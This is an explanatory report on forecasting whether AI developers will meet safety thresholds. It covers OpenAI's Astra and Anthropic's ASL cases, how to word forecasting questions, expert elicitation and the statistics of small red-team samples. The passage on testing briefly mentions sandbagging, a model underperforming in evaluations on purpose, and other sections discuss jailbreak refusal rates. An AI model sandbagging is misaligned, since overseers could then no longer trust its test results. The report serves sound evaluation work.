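# Forecasting whether AI developers will meet safety thresholds: small samples, correlated errors and how to state the odds

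## What does it mean for a developer to meet a threshold?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks. In these, each company names in advance the abilities that would make its systems dangerous and the protections it will add once a system has them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading developers committed to setting thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless they reduced it, and laws in the European Union and California increasingly require such frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the research organisation METR, which found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of twelve published policies.

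*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a point, set in advance, above which further precautions become necessary. Forecasters estimate the probability that a developer will meet one by some date, both in surveys and on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Developers make forecasts too. OpenAI's policy, for example, is to treat a model with extreme caution if the company merely expects it to reach the top danger level. But a figure such as 30% means little until the forecaster has specified the event, and specifying it takes some work for thresholds.

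### Capability thresholds and safety requirements

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that, once a system reaches it, calls for stronger safeguards. A safety requirement is a stated level of safety that a system or its developer must show, such as a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Meeting a capability threshold is bad news and meeting a safety requirement is good news, yet people use the word "threshold" for both. (Usage varies in other ways as well. Schuett and colleagues fold the required protections into their definition of a capability threshold, while noting that others use the term for the capability alone, as OpenAI does.)

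OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains both kinds. The company tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model reaches High if it significantly widens existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it may open an unprecedented one. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold.

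The same framework also requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at High must meet this requirement before release, and a model at Critical must also meet it during development. In the same announcement, OpenAI stated that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. A headline that day reading "Astra meets OpenAI's threshold" would therefore have been true both as a warning about the model's capabilities and as a reassurance about its safeguards.

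Outsiders will find the safety requirement harder to check than the Critical threshold, because the threshold describes things that a model does, whereas "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached. OpenAI chooses a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, then judges whether the safeguards together are sufficient. Part of its evidence for Astra was a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, a large improvement on the 59% refused by an earlier model, GPT‑5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, though automated classifiers and monitoring provide further layers of protection.

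Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, states its safety requirements more loosely. For each capability threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic cannot commit to following them alone. It also concedes that parties may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment.

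A developer has some reason to delay declaring that it has crossed a capability threshold, since the declaration brings cost and delay, and to be quick to declare that it has met a safety requirement. The 166 experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that conflicts of interest can distort the process and that companies may understate risks. The record since then is more mixed, because both OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted safeguards before they were sure that they had to.

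### Crossing the line, testing for it and saying so

"The model reached the threshold" can mean that the model has the ability the threshold describes, that test results indicate it does, or that the developer has determined that the model met the threshold. A determination is a developer's formal statement that a model has or has not met a threshold. Any of the three can be true without the others.

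Under OpenAI's written framework, a high test score alone does not determine that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI has chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the danger level. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, weighs the scores with all other evidence, including doubts about the tests themselves. It can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as trials in which experts try to draw out the dangerous behaviour. The group sends its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

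Tests can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to get work out of the same model. A model might also perform worse in tests than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. Scores can be too high if the model saw the answers in training, which is called contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination and built a new set of 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did far better on these than GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI also relied on expert-led trials, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and, in a hardened operating system, went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

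The Astra case shows that the answer to a forecasting question can depend on what it means to meet a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in the model. Three days later, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI made that classification on 1 September. Suppose the question "Will an OpenAI model reach Critical in cybersecurity?" had closed on 31 August. If the question concerns ability, the answer is probably yes, given how soon the classification followed. If it concerns test results, the answer is unclear, because the results had alarmed OpenAI but it did not yet consider them sufficient to classify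 the model as Critical. If it concerns OpenAI's formal determination, the answer is no.

Outsiders can usually confirm only what the developer has stated. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so third parties struggle to verify that a threshold has been crossed. A forecast that anyone can later score is therefore usually about an announcement, and the probability of an announcement can differ considerably from the probability that the model has the dangerous ability. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a model will have the ability by the end of the year. She gives a 70% chance that the developer will say so by then if it is true, and a 5% chance that the developer will say so if it is false. The probability of an announcement is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44. Someone who took that 44% for the chance that the ability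 exists would understate her estimate by 16 percentage points.

### Claude Opus 4 and the argument over "ASL-3"

The standard example is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time was based on AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which included training a model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defending its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against opportunistic theft. The ASL-3 protections must withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

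Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and stated in the same announcement that it had not determined whether the model required those protections. It described the step as precautionary and provisional. The explanation lies in where the policy placed the burden of proof. A model needed the stronger protections if it reached a capability threshold, but also if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. Anthropic had been able to rule out ASL-3 risks for every previous model. For Claude Opus 4 it could not, and it wanted more detailed study before reaching a conclusion. (It did rule out that the model needed ASL-4, and that its sibling Claude Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3.)

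This was a precautionary determination, in which a developer applies a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule out a crossing, without claiming that one has occurred. OpenAI's August statement about Astra was another. As for the three events, in May 2025 it was unknown whether the crossing had happened, the test results were inconclusive, and the developer had announced only that it did not know.

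Manifold, a prediction market where people trade with play money, already had an open question titled *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, with a deadline of 31 December 2025. The question's creator had specified an announcement made "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". After the release, the creator quoted Anthropic's sentence about activating the ASL-3 standards and proposed to resolve the question YES the next morning unless someone objected. One person objected that Anthropic was specifically not claiming that Claude Opus 4 was ASL-3, only that it could not rule it out. The creator agreed that this was a relevant form of hedging and decided to wait for a final determination.

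Both sides had a case because the meaning of ASL-3 had changed. The creator's definition came from Anthropic's own policy, which had used the term for systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that show low-level autonomy. In its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic used ASL-3 for a class of protections and a separate term, Capability Threshold, for the level of ability. Claude Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model from the day of its release if the term means the protections, but nobody knew whether it was one if the term means the ability. The creator was right to wait, mainly because the question included the words "without hedging".

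A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised the same puzzle, asking how Anthropic distinguishes a model that has reached ASL-3 from one it treats as if it had. The distinction may matter little for safety, since the protections are the same either way, but it can change whether a forecasting question resolves yes or no.

### Thresholds that change while a question is open

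A developer can also remove a risk category from its framework before a forecasting question about it closes. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the first version of its framework, which dated from December 2023. The new version no longer covered persuasion, a change reported in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). OpenAI said that the risks of persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would handle them through its rules of use and by investigating misuse. It also abolished the Low and Medium levels, which it described as streamlining. It split the old category of model autonomy, kept self-improvement as a tracked category, and moved the rest to a research list, along with nuclear and radiological risks. Open questions about persuasion could no longer be checked against the framework, as the organisers of one forecasting survey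 from that winter discovered.

Anthropic made deeper changes to its policy in version 3.0, announced on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Under the previous version, the company had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of others from the more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. It also organises those recommendations around arguments for safety instead of ASLs, though "ASL-3" remains the name of a set of protections. After these changes, a question written in 2025 about whether Anthropic would "reach ASL-4" would have been hard to resolve cleanly. Anthropic had never settled on a threshold for cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues trace how it put off defining one in version 2.2 and then dropped the category in version 3.0. Four more versions of the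 policy took effect between April and July 2026.

OpenAI is revising its framework again. It wrote in the 2025 version that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite was under way on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra against a Critical cyber threshold worded almost exactly as it was in April 2025. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company linked the rewrite to its models approaching or crossing the thresholds. If that is typical, frameworks are most likely to change when questions about them are close to being settled.

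### What a good question must fix

A question's resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether it resolves as yes or no. For a threshold question, they must first name who decides. At OpenAI, the leadership decides, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, on which it made a determination in November 2026, also includes the company's own finding in its definition, because Anthropic will consider the threshold met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold. A question writer who wants an independent verdict therefore has to name someone else to give it.

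The criteria must also name the document and its version. OpenAI now has two that might qualify, because in May it added its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how its practices line up with new laws, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Comparisons between companies are more error-prone because companies can define their thresholds differently. OpenAI defines its High cyber threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind, in the September 2025 text that Anterola and colleagues reproduce, defines its own by whether the model adds expected harm at severe scale. The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

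The developer may also drop the category. The question writer can count that as a no or declare the question void, and the two rules produce different probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer drops the category before making any determination, and a 30% chance of a positive determination if the category survives. The probability of yes is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% under the first rule and 30% under the second, which covers only the cases in which the category survives. Voiding seems fairer, but if developers tend to revise a threshold as their models come near it, the void questions will include many of those that were closest to yes, and the remaining ones will make crossings look rarer than they are.

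A usable question might be: "By 31 December 2027, will OpenAI state in a system card or on its website that one of its models has met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, as worded in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework? A statement that OpenAI cannot rule this out counts as no. If OpenAI replaces the wording, a statement under the new wording counts only if a named referee judges the new threshold at least as demanding. If OpenAI abolishes the category first, the question is void." The wording is clumsy, but every clause addresses a problem that has already occurred or nearly occurred.

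### Probability, calibration and the other basic terms

In these forecasts, a probability is a degree of belief. Astra either had critical cyber capabilities on 7 August 2026 or it didn't, and no random process would decide which. A forecaster who said 70% was describing her own uncertainty. She would have considered 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that paid one dollar if Astra turned out to have those capabilities.

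We can hardly call one such forecast right or wrong, but we can judge a collection of them by its calibration, which is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives each of 50 events a 30% chance is well calibrated at that level if about 15 of them happen, but not if 30 do.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Unlike calibration, the Brier score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing events that will happen from those that will not. If 30% of events happen, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish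 between events and her Brier score is 0.21.

A confidence interval is a range that expresses the uncertainty of a measurement. Across repeated samples, a stated share of such intervals, commonly 95%, contain the true value. If a model succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts at a task, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 40% to 60%.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Suppose two tests each give a wrong verdict 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both tests are wrong 1% of the time. That rises to 5.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if the correlation is 1, in which case the second test adds nothing to the first.

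## How do forecasters turn thin evidence into a probability?

A forecaster who wants to know whether a developer will meet a capability threshold next year typically has a handful of earlier cases, some test scores and the opinions of people who know the field. She also has little to check her methods against. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. (Language models drafted most of that review, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

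### Base rates from earlier crossings

A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past. To get one, a forecaster needs a set of comparable cases and a rule for what to count. Suppose she has followed three developers for three years and counted four announcements of a new danger level. That is 4/9, or about 0.44, announcements per developer per year. If announcements arrive at a steady rate, a given developer has a 1 − e^(−0.44) = 36% chance of making at least one in the coming year. If she excludes two of the four because they were precautionary determinations, the rate halves and the chance falls to 20%.

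Forecasters face the same choice with the real cases. Anthropic's ASL-3 step for Claude Opus 4 was precautionary, OpenAI's classification of Astra was a formal finding about one model, and Anthropic's determination of November 2026 concerned the whole company. The record is also short. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

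If no developer has reached a level before, the forecaster has to use the rate for a lower one. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections 20 months after publishing its first policy. At a constant rate of one level per 20 months, the chance of reaching the next level within a year is 1 − e^(−12/20) = 45%. A single interval is weak evidence, especially when it ended in a precautionary step, and higher thresholds probably take longer to reach. The 45% is still a useful starting point, because a forecaster who ends up at 10% should be able to name the evidence that led her to lower it.

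In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use base rates more narrowly. They work at SaferAI, which models the risk of harm from AI. They first estimate how much damage a type of attack does without AI, since historical records exist for that, and a specialist then reviews the figures. To test whether the review would catch errors, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three, which is reassuring, though they tested only one person. They found too little data to set a base rate for the risk that AI adds, so they used other evidence.

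### Extrapolating a trend to the threshold

Trend extrapolation needs repeated measurements of the same quantity and a threshold on the same scale. The threshold is usually harder to find. *AI and Biological Risk* (2025), a post on a forecasting blog, tried to estimate when AI could substantially help experts develop novel biological weapons, which is roughly OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology. Few published tests measured this, so the post instead used METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

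GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate, and horizons had been doubling about every four months. Reaching 8 hours takes log₂(480/137) ≈ 1.8 doublings, and rounding to two gives April 2026. The horizon at 80% success had historically been about a quarter as long, so reaching 8 hours at that rate would take two more doublings, until around December 2026. The forecast put the median date for the threshold in late 2026, on the assumption that a model this reliable could give experts the kind of help in question.

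Assuming a doubling time of six months instead of four moves the 8-hour mark from about March 2026 to July. The assumption connecting software tasks to weapons research is even weaker, and the author conceded that such measures are "at best very weak proxies for biorisk capabilities". It was also unclear how much help would count as significant. In November 2026, FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, a forecast apparently written by an AI system, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2, the company's next threshold for chemistry and biology. It attributed this to persistent errors of scientific judgement, which a time horizon on software tasks may not capture.

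Measurements can also stop being informative before the threshold is reached. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The best models then get nearly full marks, so the curve flattens even if ability keeps rising. The researchers also want monitoring that can detect sudden jumps, which an extrapolated line will miss.

### From an expected score to a probability

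Extrapolation alone gives a date or a score. To get a probability, the forecaster also has to estimate how wrong that figure might be. Suppose a model is on course to score 55 on a test a year from now, and the developer's threshold is near 60. Taken literally, this forecast means the model will not have crossed the threshold by then.

Progress may be faster or slower than the trend, and she puts the standard deviation of that error at 4 points. (A standard deviation is a typical size of error. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about two-thirds are smaller than this.) The scores behind the trend are also noisy measurements of ability, which adds an error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the two errors are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add, so the total error has a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. The threshold is then one standard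 deviation above the expected score, and the chance of crossing it is about 16% under the normal curve.

So far she has treated the threshold of 60 as exact. But developers write most thresholds in words, so somebody has to guess which score corresponds to a phrase such as "substantially uplift". If the error in that guess has a standard deviation of 5, the total standard deviation becomes √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1. The 5-point gap is then only 0.71 standard deviations, and the chance of crossing the threshold rises to about 24%.

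Here extra uncertainty raised the probability because the expected score was below the threshold. If the expected score had been 65, the same change would have lowered the probability from 84% to 76%. Forecasters who ignore a source of error therefore give probabilities too close to 0% or 100%.

### From a crossing to a declaration

The 24% is the chance that the model has the ability. To get the chance of a declaration, forecasters need two more numbers. Suppose the developer declares 80% of true crossings before the deadline and, through caution or a misread test, also declares one in 10% of cases where none has occurred. The chance of a declaration is then 0.24 × 0.8 + 0.76 × 0.1 ≈ 27%.

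About 19 of those 27 percentage points come from true crossings and 8 from false ones. If a declaration comes, the chance that the model really has the ability is therefore about 72%. A forecaster who only multiplied 24% by 80% would get 19% and miss the false declarations.

The 80% and the 10% describe how a company behaves, so forecasters can't get them from trends in test scores. Given the same model and test results, a developer that stands to lose a lot by declaring a crossing might do so in only 50% of cases where the model has crossed the threshold and 2% of cases where it hasn't, which lowers the chance of a declaration to 14%. If the developer is very cautious, those rates might be 95% and 30%, which raises the chance to 46%.

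Several incentives affect these rates. FutureSearch put the chance that Anthropic would make a formal determination equivalent to ASL-4 by 21 May 2027 at 78%. One reason it gave for doubt was that a newly public company might worry about liability and describe new safeguards as policy updates. Liability can also encourage a declaration, since investors may sue over a known risk that a company left out of its filings. FutureSearch also expected a risk report around February 2027, which would give Anthropic a natural occasion to make the determination. The readiness of safeguards probably matters too, since a declaration is easier once the required work is done, as OpenAI judged it to be for Astra.

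The two rates also depend on the score. A developer is more likely to take precautions over a model that scores 59 than over one that scores 45, even though neither has crossed the threshold. The 10% figure averages over these cases, so a forecaster who learns that the model is very close to the threshold should raise the figure.

### Splitting the event into stages

Estimating the crossing first and the declaration second is a simple form of staged decomposition. Murray, Barrett and colleagues discuss how many stages to use. Smaller stages are easier to estimate, and someone may already have run a test that matches each one. But every split makes the forecaster specify particular routes to the event, and she will miss some that an expert would have allowed for in an overall judgement. Two experts may also picture different mechanisms for adjacent stages, in which case the combined figure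 doesn't correspond to any coherent scenario. Murray and colleagues advise forecasters to stop splitting once an expert can estimate each stage, and not to split at all where good data exist on the overall outcome.

The more common mistake is to multiply the stages' probabilities afterwards as if the stages were independent. Suppose a declaration requires the model to gain an ability, the tests to reveal it, and the developer to announce it before the deadline. A forecaster who gives each stage a 50% chance and multiplies them gets 12.5%.

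Suppose that her 50% for each stage came from not knowing whether progress would be fast or slow. The two are equally likely, and every stage has an 80% chance in a fast year and a 20% chance in a slow one. All three stages happen with probability 0.8³ = 51% in a fast year and 0.2³ = 0.8% in a slow year. The average is 26%, more than double her answer. Multiplying still works if each factor is the chance of a stage given that the earlier ones have happened. If the model gains the ability, the year is probably a fast one, so the chance that the tests reveal the ability rises to 68%. If the tests do reveal it, the chance of an announcement rises to 76%. The product 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.76 is again 26%.

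In SaferAI's method, forecasters estimate each step's probability assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The method combines these estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it influences. A cause shared by several steps, such as an attacker's skill, can be included separately in the diagram. The published version is a simplification. It does not link an attack's chance of success to the number of people who attempt it, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. It also omits the usual allowance for routes that nobody listed, so the result will be too low if the list is incomplete.

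A fuller network would need more numbers, most of them from experts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that simpler methods in cybersecurity often treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated. Bayesian networks can represent the dependence, but the paper finds that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from experts. A forecaster with little data may do better with three carefully conditioned stages than with thirty rough ones.

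### Asking experts: the IDEA protocol

Structured expert elicitation is a family of procedures for getting numbers from experts while limiting some well-known biases. RAND researchers developed one of the oldest, the Delphi method, in the early 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. SaferAI uses a modified Delphi called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, traces IDEA to Australian work on biosecurity. Researchers later tested the whole protocol in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011.

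First, each expert investigates the question and answers alone. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, gives an example of such a question. Experts saw the hardest task on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, that a hypothetical model could solve more than nine times out of ten. They then estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. The study's method repeats this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. The answers provide a rough curve from benchmark score to probability, which later users can apply to a new model once its score is known.

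For each question, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the extremes. Hemming and colleagues recommend asking for the extremes first, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it. They drop the confidence rating when the question is about a single event, since it would be a probability about a probability. An expert asked whether OpenAI will declare a second Critical threshold by a given date might give a low of 10%, a high of 40% and a best guess of 25%.

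The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them to share evidence and find out where they have read the question differently. They don't have to agree. SaferAI brings in superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, to probe the experts' reasoning. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

SaferAI departs from the guide by giving its experts base rates and incident reports with the questions. Hemming and colleagues advise holding back background data until after the first round, because experts may anchor on it. Experts who are new to forecasting may need this material, but seeing it makes the first-round answers less independent than they look.

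*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine attack scenarios. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates. Some experts were much surer of their answers than others. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. This widening spread is a problem for threshold forecasts, which are usually about models more capable than any the experts have seen.

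A single scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so the team also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but they predicted less total risk and showed less uncertainty, especially about highly capable AI. In a check using two similar benchmarks, their estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the simulated experts are consistent, but their estimates could all be wrong in the same direction. The team advises against using any of its exact figures for decisions at this stage.

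### Carrying the ranges through with Monte Carlo simulation

SaferAI combines an expert's ranges for the different stages using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, would produce a range too wide to be of much use.

SaferAI first turns each set of answers into a curve. For probabilities, it fits a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities, it uses a related curve called PERT, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the ends of the range and m is the most likely value. If an expert thinks 20 attacks a year is most likely but the number could be anywhere from 10 to 90, the mean is 30. It is higher than 20 because the range extends much further above 20 than below it.

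The computer then picks one expert at random, draws one value for each stage from that expert's curves, and calculates the result. One draw might give a 31% chance that the model crosses the threshold, a 78% chance that the developer declares a crossing if it does, and an 8% chance that the developer declares one if it doesn't. Together these give a 30% chance of a declaration. A draw from a more sceptical expert might be 12%, 65% and 5%, which gives a 12% chance of a declaration. After thousands of draws, the average result is the probability to report, and the spread indicates how much that probability could change if the experts learned more.

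Taking all the values in one draw from the same expert changes the result. Suppose one expert gives each of two necessary stages a 20% chance and another gives each an 80% chance. Averaging the experts' estimates for each stage, then multiplying, gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Multiplying each expert's own estimates first gives 4% and 64%, which average to 34%. The second answer is better if the experts disagree about something that affects both stages, such as the general speed of progress.

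The simulation adds no evidence of its own. SaferAI treats an expert's best guess as the most likely value, but Hemming and colleagues don't define the term, so some experts may have given a median or mean instead. They also say that no standard procedure yet exists for fitting curves to IDEA answers. SaferAI's ranges describe uncertainty about average values, so Murray, Barrett and colleagues expect to underestimate the total risk where rare, extreme outcomes cause much of the damage.

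### The ASL-4 date questions

Forecasters often want to know when a threshold will fall, and for that they can spread the probability over a series of dates. In 2025 people did this on the forecasting platform Metaculus and on Manifold for ASL-4, the level above the one at which Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* copied its criteria from a Metaculus question and offered a separate contract for each half-year. These were the prices in September and December 2025:

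| ASL-4 reached before | September 2025 | December 2025 | Probability added since the previous date (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% | 6 |
| mid-2026 | 14% | 12% | 6 |
| 2027 | 20% | 20% | 8 |
| mid-2027 | 29% | 35% | 15 |
| 2028 | 43% | 50% | 15 |
| mid-2028 | 48% | 48% | −2 |
| 2029 | 52% | 52% | 4 |
| mid-2029 | 55% | 55% | 3 |
| 2030 | 59% | 59% | 4 |
| mid-2030 | 63% | 63% | 4 |

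The last column shows that traders thought 2027 was the most likely year, with a 30% chance, and left 37% for dates after mid-2030 or for never. They gave the period before mid-2026 only 12% to 14%, far below the 45% chance within a year that the single 20-month interval suggests.

The −2 is impossible, because anything that happens before 2028 also happens before mid-2028. The prices on *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* were consistent in September, but someone then apparently bid up the contracts for mid-2027 and 2028 and not the later ones. Any trader could have made a guaranteed profit by selling the 2028 contract at 50 and buying the mid-2028 one at 48. Only five people had traded on the question, so the prices are better read as a few individuals' opinions than as a market consensus.

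The related Metaculus questions had even fewer forecasters. Three people contributed to Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), which was about level 4 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they estimated 16 October 2027. Two contributed to Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), on automated AI research, and they expected level 4 on 14 August 2027 and level 5 on 22 February 2028. Such exact dates suggest far more knowledge than two or three people could have had.

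The event was poorly defined from the start. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In January 2025, Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* stood at 6% for an announcement by the end of that year, while its description of the level still included the words "not yet defined". Two months later, Anthropic added a weapons threshold above ASL-3 and split its AI research threshold in two. The date question listed all three as possible routes to ASL-4, with a warning that the lower research threshold might not be enough by itself.

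Anthropic announced no ASL-4 model in 2025, which is consistent with the low probabilities given for that year. Forecasts for later dates are harder to resolve because the company stopped organising its recommendations by ASL in February 2026, so someone has to decide whether a newer threshold is close enough to ASL-4. FutureSearch accepted three as equivalents, including the one for automated AI research, but still concluded that the determination of November 2026 did not count, since it named no model and relied partly on expected progress. On a looser reading, ASL-4 arrived that month, and the Manifold traders had given that half-year a probability of 8%.

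## What can a small number of tests show?

Estimates of what a model can do often start from a small number of tests. An evaluator may run a model through a simulated cyberattack ten times, or send it a few hundred harmful requests and count the refusals. But a safety requirement may concern failures that happen once in 1,000 uses or less often.

### No failures in n trials

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. (Trials that share a cause carry less information than their number suggests.) The model gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

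p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so the limit is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 clean trials the exact limit is 9.5%, and the rule gives 10%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 100 | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
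|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | below 0.1% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | below 0.1% | 5% |

A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. It takes 2,995 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4,700 trials, because the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 4.7 divided by the number of trials.

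The formula also works for perfect scores, with success and failure swapped. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the main set of cyber tasks had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If those six are a fair sample of long tasks, the 95% lower limit on the share the model can solve is 0.05^(1/6) = 61%. AISI was estimating the model's time horizon at 80% success, and a perfect score on six tasks can't establish a rate that high. AISI likewise notes that it has too few long tasks to tell where the model's reliability would begin to fall.

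### What a clean red-team record is worth

In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output from a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out what eight public test suites could establish about a model that produced no harmful outputs on them. The suites range in size from 250 prompts (XSTest) to 2,100 questions (a subset of SafetyBench). Kaur assumed a true rate of harm and calculated the probability of false certification, which is the chance that a model with that rate would still produce no harmful outputs in the test.

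At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, that probability is 73% for StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 59% for AdvBench, which has 520. Such a model would pass even the largest suite 12% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take the 2,995 trials derived above. At a rate of 1 in 100, however, 299 prompts are enough to reach 5%, and seven of the eight suites have that many. Benchmarks of the usual size are therefore useful for assessing common harms but provide very little information about rare ones.

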